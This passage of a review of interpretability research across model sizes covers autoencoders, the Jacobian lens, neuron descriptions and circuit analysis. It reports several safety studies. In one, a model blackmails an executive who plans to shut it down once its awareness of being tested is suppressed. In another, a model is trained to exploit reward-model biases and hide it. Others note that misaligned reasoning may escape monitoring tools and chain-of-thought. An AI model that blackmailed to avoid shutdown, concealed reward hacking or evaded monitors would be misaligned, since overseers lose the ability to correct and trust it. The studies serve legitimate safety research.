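Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained these autoencoders for two of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.6. They ran five tests in which they could predict what information an activation contained. Scores improved with training for all three models, although some gains were small. On one classification test, for example, the Opus score rose from 83% to 86%.

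Among the models compared, Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained throughout, yet its descriptions did best on four of the five tests. The researchers say that this is not a controlled comparison across scale, because both the models and the amount of training differed. So although the paper shows that descriptions become more informative as the autoencoder trains, it doesn't show the same effect from increasing the model's size.

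Even a controlled comparison would have a confound, because each verbalizer begins as a copy of the model it describes. If Opus got better descriptions, its activations might be clearer, which would make large models easier to interpret, or its verbalizer might be better at writing descriptions. In the second case, small models might benefit just as much if researchers could train a large model to describe their activations. Puglisi and colleagues did something similar when they used language models with billions of parameters to describe a tiny digit recogniser.

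### A small part that people can read

A full description of an activation may be unnecessary. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, tried to find only the part that contains what a model is ready to put into words.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model writes, at that point or later. The effect in any one prompt depends on the context, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts. For each layer this gives a matrix

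J = average of ∂(final-layer activation at token t′) / ∂(this layer's activation at token t)

where t′ is either t or a later token. Multiplying an activation by J translates it into the terms of the final layer, and the model's usual last step then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. Once the researchers have computed J, reading a layer takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

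These lists often contain steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider". When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, from earlier to later layers.

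About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that such small combinations can express, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. To test whether most of the reasoning happened in the other 90% or more, they used 90 questions with one unspoken step, like the spider question. They found the direction for the unspoken step without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Replacing the inside part with another concept's produced the expected new answer 61% of the time. Replacing the outside part did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also held the relevant J-space contents fixed. Most of the influence on the answer therefore went through the part inside the J-space.

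Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its scores on translation, summarising and two-step reasoning fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

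If large models generally work this way, counting features exaggerates how hard they are to interpret. Many features do routine work, such as tracking the digits of a page number. A larger model might have a thousand times as many features and still reason with a few dozen words at a time. An explanation of one of its deliberate decisions would then be no longer than one for a small model.

It is unknown whether the J-space stays this small as models grow. On a set of 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken step changed the answer as expected 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Haiku's lower rate could also mean that the lens works less well on that model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace changes with size, or whether smaller models have an equally rich one.

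The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests it detected intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

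For safety, the main worry is behaviour that never enters the J-space. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it processed the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The lens had detected something that affected the model's behaviour and that its actions alone would not have revealed. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer needs the J-space, just as writing Spanish does not, so the absence of warning signs there is weak evidence that a model is safe.

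### The comparison with the brain

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working unconsciously and in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has several of the workspace's functions, including making information available for report and for many kinds of reasoning. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

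Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discussed the results with the Anthropic team before publication. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also consider it an important step for interpretability, whatever it implies about consciousness, because it reveals contents that the model does not report.

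Some of their reservations matter for interpretability. On their theory, the brain's workspace has dedicated neurons with long connections. The J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so a researcher can't isolate it by looking at particular neurons and depends on the lens being accurate. Twenty-five active concepts also seemed too many to them, since human working memory is usually estimated at three or four items. Later experiments suggested that many of the 25 overlap in meaning. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

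They also asked whether information enters the J-space all at once, as it does in the brain, or gradually. In an experiment added after their first draft, the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names. The early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion, but from a little over a third of the way through, the activations settled on one country or the other. A list that names one country is easier to interpret than a mixture. Dehaene and Naccache also cite a caution from earlier work at Anthropic. A model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them, so what a model can put into words may be a poor guide to its routine calculations.

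### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Capable models could also make interpretability easier by doing the work themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained the Haiku model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

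Agents had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in its scoring. Agents using natural language autoencoders could do this without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected the chocolate to the other behaviours.

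The successful autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. Others, trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, revealed individual biases but not the motive behind them. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

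Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens in a similar role. An agent built on Opus 4.6 assessed 18 claims about what the model had represented internally in six transcripts, and another language model marked its answers out of ten. On four of the transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with natural language autoencoders. On the unexpected Russian reply, it scored 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoders, because no word specific to Russian appeared in the lens's lists before "vodka". But the test favours the autoencoders, since the accepted answers came from the paper that introduced them.

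Neither experiment varied the size of the model under audit, so neither shows that larger models are easier to audit. Agents of this kind could examine far more of a large model than people ever will, but they could also examine a small model more completely. The agents mainly reduce the amount of human attention needed, which was one of the main reasons to think that large models were impractical to interpret.

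Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. In 2026, Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

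Lindsey partly attributes the change to the models' growing ability to reason without writing anything down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These more capable models are therefore harder to follow than their predecessors for someone who relies on written reasoning, who needs tools such as the Jacobian lens to study the reasoning that the models don't write down.

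## How readable neurons and features are at different model sizes

To test whether readability changes with model size, researchers have mostly taken one neuron or feature at a time, described what activates it, and checked the description. The results depend a good deal on how they check it, and few experiments have compared models that differ only in size.

### Scores for descriptions of neurons

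In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which automated the work of describing neurons. Their main subject was GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 some of the passages that activated it most strongly, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. GPT-4 then received only the description and some other passages, and guessed the neuron's activation at every token. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations:

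score = covariance(guesses, real activations) / (standard deviation of guesses × standard deviation of real activations)

Perfect guesses would score 1 and useless ones about 0. Guesses that score 0.7 account for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity, because 0.7² is 0.49.

Descriptions of most neurons scored poorly. On a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron, the descriptions of 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7. On random passages alone, only 732 (0.2%) did. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations often failed to fit the weaker ones, which make up most of its activity on ordinary text.

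Bills and colleagues also applied the method to a series of models of different sizes. On the mixed passages, average scores fell as the models got larger. Much of the fall was due to depth, because larger models have more layers and scores dropped with each layer from about the sixteenth onwards. In the shallower layers, scores on random passages rose with model size. So a neuron at a given depth was not clearly harder to describe in a larger model, but a larger model had more neurons at the depths where descriptions failed.

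A neuron can score low because it has no simple role, because GPT-4 missed the role, or because GPT-4 described the role correctly but predicted the activations badly. The 2023 scores are therefore better used as a lower limit on how many neurons people can describe than as an estimate of that number.

They also assume that one description should cover everything a neuron does. *NeuronScope* (2026) drops that assumption. Its language-model agents sort the passages that activate a neuron into clusters by meaning, then write and refine a separate description of each cluster. One neuron might have a cluster for causation and another for uses of prepositions. The paper tests the method on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models come from three families with different designs and training data, so a difference between their scores would be weak evidence about the effect of size.

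### People judging image models

The largest experiment with human judges tested vision models. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. A unit is either a neuron or a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

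Participants saw one set of images that activated a unit strongly and another set that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images and had to pick the one that would activate the unit more. Someone guessing would be right half the time. The participants did not have to put the pattern into words, which avoids one weakness of the GPT-4 method. A person can see that a unit responds to a certain texture without having a name for it.

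Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to judge. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a 2014 network, and some of the most recent did worse.

This is good evidence against the idea that units automatically become readable with scale, but weak evidence about large language models. The nine networks had between about 7 million and 90 million parameters, so even the largest was smaller than GPT-2 small. They also differed in architecture and training method, which could have hidden an effect of size. And people can take in an image at a glance, while a neuron in a language model may respond to something several sentences back. The same design would work for language models, though, and using it on one family at several sizes would be more informative than most existing evidence.

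### How large a dictionary a model needs

By 2024, the largest laboratories had mostly switched from describing neurons to describing features, which they extracted with sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and examining them doesn't reveal what the missing part represents.

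Making the dictionary larger brought diminishing returns. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a feature for it.

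In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They changed the training method so that only 7% of the features were inactive. To measure what the dictionary missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and had the model predict text. Its loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute, so someone who studied only the features would be studying a considerably weaker model.

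Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model under study, which Templeton and colleagues did not. With the same number of features active per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and each increase in dictionary size reduced the error by less. This is the clearest measurement supporting the view that larger models are harder to interpret, but it concerns how large a complete dictionary must be. The features that a dictionary does find in a large model could be as easy to read as those from a small one.

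Later work suggested that features can be less reliable than they look. People usually judge a feature by the passages that activate it. If those passages are all about bridges, it looks like a bridge feature, but it may stay inactive for many other passages about bridges. Claire Tian and colleagues tested for this in a 2025 paper, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new text with the same properties as a feature's activating passages, then checked whether the feature responded. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to respond. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, in all seven kinds of autoencoder they tried. Since Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries, this suggests that increasing a model's size indirectly makes its features less reliable detectors of what they are described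 as detecting.

Training the same autoencoder twice can also give two different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both, according to their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A feature found in only one run may still be useful, but a list of such features can't be the list of concepts the model uses. Autoencoders can even find features with plausible descriptions in transformers with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A good average description score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect what the model learned in training.

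Researchers have still built dictionaries for larger models. Neuronpedia, a website where they share them, lists some for Llama 3.3 70B and Olmo 3 32B as well as many for smaller models, so groups outside the largest laboratories can work with a model of 70 billion parameters. But each team chooses its own layer, dictionary width and training text, so comparing the dictionaries' scores by model size would not isolate the effect of size.

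A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, reviewed the early progress with autoencoders. A year earlier, its author would have ranked superposition first among the open problems, followed by how to get from the pieces of a very large model to an understanding of the whole. Finding more pieces does not solve the second problem.

### Probes for places, dates and truth

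Probes are the one method that has repeatedly worked better on larger models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The table shows the share of variation the probes explained on names not seen in training, for three sizes of Llama 2.

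| What the probe predicts | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The gains were greatest for more obscure knowledge. The training data for all of these models contains a lot about where Paris is, but much less about where a street corner in Queens is. This suggests that the probes did better on the 70-billion-parameter model largely because it had learned more, since a probe cannot find a location that the model never learned. Larger models also have wider activations, which give the probe more numbers to work with.

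A better test of readability would compare only facts that the large and small models both know. If the probe still did better on the large model, that would mean the large model stores those facts in a more accessible form.

Samuel Marks and Tegmark came closer to this in *The Geometry of Truth*, also from 2023. They gave Llama 2 models simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar" and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these directions often reflected superficial properties of the statements. In larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups, and a probe trained on one topic worked better on others. Greater factual knowledge doesn't fully explain this difference, because even a small model can correctly identify where Chicago is. The larger models seem to have had something closer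 to a general concept of truth, much as Olah's curve predicts for stronger models. But the statements were short and uncontroversial, so a direction that separates true ones from false ones may instead track what is commonly believed.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee and colleagues, tested seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters for neurons that represent more than 100 properties, such as whether a text is in French. Each probe could use only a few neurons at a time, so it could succeed only if the information was concentrated in them. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but the effect of size varied. Some properties had a neuron of their own only once the model was large enough. In other cases, a small model had one neuron for a general property, while a larger model had several for more specific ones. Other properties showed little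 change with size.

### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers were wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis. Now at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata started the neuron-description project at OpenAI and helped produce the early evidence that neurons were tangled. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that the essay won praise across the industry, including from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

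A well-known example of a confusing neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which would make the pairing arbitrary. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new reading that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, one description covers both. Unlike superposition, this reading predicts that the neuron should respond to the V shape on other objects, and respond less to cats photographed from behind.

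Cammarata takes back a second example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

The essay's evidence on size comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. Cammarata added design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller networks had coarser concepts.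 For example, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. This resembles the splitting that Gurnee and colleagues found in language models.

If these results hold up, design affects readability far more than size does, at least in image models. They also suggest an alternative to what Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did when they had too little capacity to represent every feature separately. Those networks put unrelated features together, but in most of the experiments the features were unrelated by construction, so there were no related ones to merge. A network trained on photographs can merge related features, such as those for sedans and hatchbacks.

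The results are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who found InceptionV1 at least as readable as newer networks. One difference is that their participants had no stake in the answer and had to predict which image would activate a unit, while Cammarata knew the networks well and was looking for the relationship between a neuron's responses. Looking for a relationship helps a person find real connections, but also makes it easy to see ones that aren't there.

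### One main job for most neurons

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Neuron activations in these models can be positive or negative, and the audits count each sign as a separate "pole". A neuron that responded to legal language when positive and to cooking when negative would count as two poles that each do one thing. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, although many also have minor related functions. Another 7% or so do two related things, and he does not yet understand about 2 to 4%.

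The older figures were much lower. Cammarata cites the 1.7% from Bills and colleagues and a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The change from 1.7% to 90% can't be attributed to size, because GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B also differ in design and training, and the tests differ even more. Bills and colleagues required a description to predict a neuron's activation token by token, including weak activations, while the audit tests whether a neuron's activations belong together.

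Whether the things a neuron responds to count as one job is partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion in neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops related offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watched this happen would see one job, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two, or none.

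Cammarata says the percentages depend on how far the audit goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activity occurred where the next word was "boat", a pattern the audit's tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but these samples were small. He asks readers to treat any single score as a broad indication.

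The essay also reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and says that dense models and mixtures of experts seem roughly alike. If about 90% of poles have one job in both a 32-billion-parameter model and a 2.8-trillion-parameter one, the chance that a given neuron makes sense barely depends on size, but the number of remaining poles grows with it. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so 2 to 4% is between 66,000 and 131,000. The same share of Kimi K3's poles would be 10 to 20 million.

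### Stronger tests on one model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran more systematic tests the following month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of what the experts contributed came from a small number of strong activations.

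Under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss falls with about the 0.05th power of training compute, so a 2.9% increase in loss would be equivalent to training the model with a little over half the compute. This estimate is rough because the law came from much older and smaller models. Still, it compares well with the 10% of compute that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, especially since they had replaced the activations at only one layer.

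Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron activates on only half of all mentions of the state. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone this way. Finally, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would have been very unlikely if the descriptions fit only the examples they were based on.

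These results are much more convincing than the essay's percentages, and also more modest. Most neurons have one kind of role or one that dominates, but the team accepts that some are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things. Descriptions work best for strong activations, which account for most of a neuron's influence. The model was roughly the same size as the one in the essay's audit, so the paper adds little evidence about whether readability changes with scale.

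### A smaller share of a larger number

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the first of these tests to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within it.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold. The table gives the group's results and the growth in parameters for each family.

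| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models were sparser, and the number of neurons a researcher would have to account for grew much more slowly than the number of parameters, but it still grew in every family. Some of that growth may come from the test. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute amount, which makes the test stricter for larger models.

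The group also questions how much of this clean selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. If the router in a mixture of experts sends one expert mostly punctuation, every neuron in that expert will look specialized for punctuation. In two such models, inneratom-ai used an ordinary clustering method instead of the router to sort the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different, because its router depends much less on the current token, and the group has not yet run this check on it. But that model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the original test left that expert untouched. With the shared expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

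### Legible neurons and understood models

Other researchers were less impressed with Cammarata's essay than the industry was. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

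Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles for which someone examining the stronger activations can see what they have in common. Hilton's is about how much of the model's working people have explained. Sharkey and colleagues' standard for that was being able to predict what a network will do on arbitrary inputs, or to control it. People could understand what most neuron poles respond to and still be unable to do either.

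Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had an accurate one-line description, a researcher would have to read about 286,000 of them to account for a single token. At five seconds each, that would take more than 16 days of nonstop reading. The descriptions also would not explain how one neuron's output changes another's, or what the attention heads moved from earlier in the text. Far fewer neurons may matter for a specific question, such as why the model named one city and not another, and an AI agent could read the descriptions in place of a person. But someone would still have to find out which neurons matter and how they combine. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people have taken the claims too far.

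Potts's objection seems too strong if neurons turn out to be legible. Researchers who can read neurons directly do not need to train a dictionary first, which leaves some variance unexplained and gives different results on every run. Gao and colleagues found that training the dictionary takes more compute as the model grows, so skipping this step would help most with the largest models. Larger models would still have more neurons, and relating them to one another would still take more work.

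Much therefore depends on whether the 90% figure holds up when people other than its author test it. inneratom-ai plans to have neurons labelled for this purpose. The most useful test would borrow from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel by asking judges who don't know the theory to predict activations, and would cover small and large models from the same family.

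## How circuits change as models grow

In circuit analysis, researchers try to explain how the parts of a model work together to produce a particular behaviour. They have done this in models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, which gives some evidence about whether the same behaviour takes more parts, or works differently, in a larger model.

### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The right name's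 logit was 3.56 higher on average, which makes that name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

They then worked backwards from the answer using a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one attention head's output with its output for a version with three unrelated names. The replacement could affect only the component they were studying, which at first was the final prediction. If the logit difference fell sharply, that head had been supplying information about the right name.

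Three heads in the later layers had this effect. They took most of their information from the position of "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. The researchers then patched the paths into the name movers to find the earlier heads that influence which name they copy. Repeating this step explained the whole process. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to make the name movers ignore both mentions of John. The name movers then copy the remaining name.

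The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and some of them do things no programmer would have planned. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers copy the name only when the regular ones are switched off, and this kind of redundancy makes simple ablations misleading.

The results also depend on how researchers switch off a head. Setting its output to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced it with the head's average output over sentences with unrelated names, which keeps information about the grammar but removes information about who is who.

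The explanation accounts for most of how one of the smallest language models does a task that can be described in one sentence, but it has gaps. It covers only attention heads, although the model cannot do the task without the feed-forward networks after the first layer. The circuit also failed the hardest tests of completeness.

### The same methods on a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did so about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, so studying them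 could not have shown how the largest version does it.

Every head and feed-forward network adds its output to the same list of numbers, so the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the right letter from a single run per question, without testing them one by one. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward networks) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to the new answer.

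Chinchilla has about 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, so a list of 32 is surprisingly short, but it covers only the last stage of the circuit. The evidence about earlier stages was preliminary, and the researchers did not cover how the model determines the correct answer.

The researchers had more trouble working out what the components represent. The "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers could compress the information these heads use to pick a letter into three dimensions without harming their performance. They guessed that this information represented a position in a list, such as "second item", which should work for any labels. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss it should have. With the digits 1 to 4, the model did badly and these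 heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The explanation is therefore partly right, but it would not reliably predict what the model does with an unusual list. It is hard to say whether size is to blame, because the smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so there is no small version of this circuit to compare. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, rather than because the task is hard for a neural network.

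### Circuits in models from one family

A fairer test of size uses tasks that small and large models can both do. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues ran such a test on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They used the indirect object task and three others, including choosing between "is" and "are". For each model with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

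Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed the indirect object task in much the same steps. Every model had name movers and S-inhibition heads, although the smallest had no duplicate token heads in its circuit. Larger models tended to use more components, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A researcher who has worked out the steps in a small model therefore knows what to look for in a larger one, but still has to find the components again.

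The parts of a circuit can also change within one model during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover early in training and later stopped, but the model kept doing the task by the same steps. The components of larger models' circuits tended to change less. Tigges and colleagues caution that this consistency may not hold for harder tasks, which a model could solve in several ways.

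In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuits for one task used 29–32% of the connections between components in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and 2.5–3.2% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 7.5 times as many heads and feed-forward networks, and so more than 50 times as many possible connections. By this rough count, its circuits had about five times as many connections, though the model had 20 times as many parameters. Similarly, inneratom-ai found that larger models needed a smaller share of a larger total number of neurons.

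The larger circuits also matched the full model less closely. They gave the right answer nearly as often, but their predicted probabilities differed from the full model's about twice as much as in the smallest model.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, a 2026 preprint, reports a similar pattern on harder language tasks. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, circuits grew from 312 components in GPT-2 Large to 487 in Llama-7B, which has roughly nine times as many parameters. The number of connections about doubled, and the circuits preserved slightly less of the model's behaviour. These models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause.

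### Venkatesh's case for architecture

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention heads matters more than the number of parameters. The paper compares three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use a different kind of attention.

In standard attention, each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The match between the query and a key determines how much attention the head pays to that position. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by attention:

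output = softmax(query · keys / √d) × values

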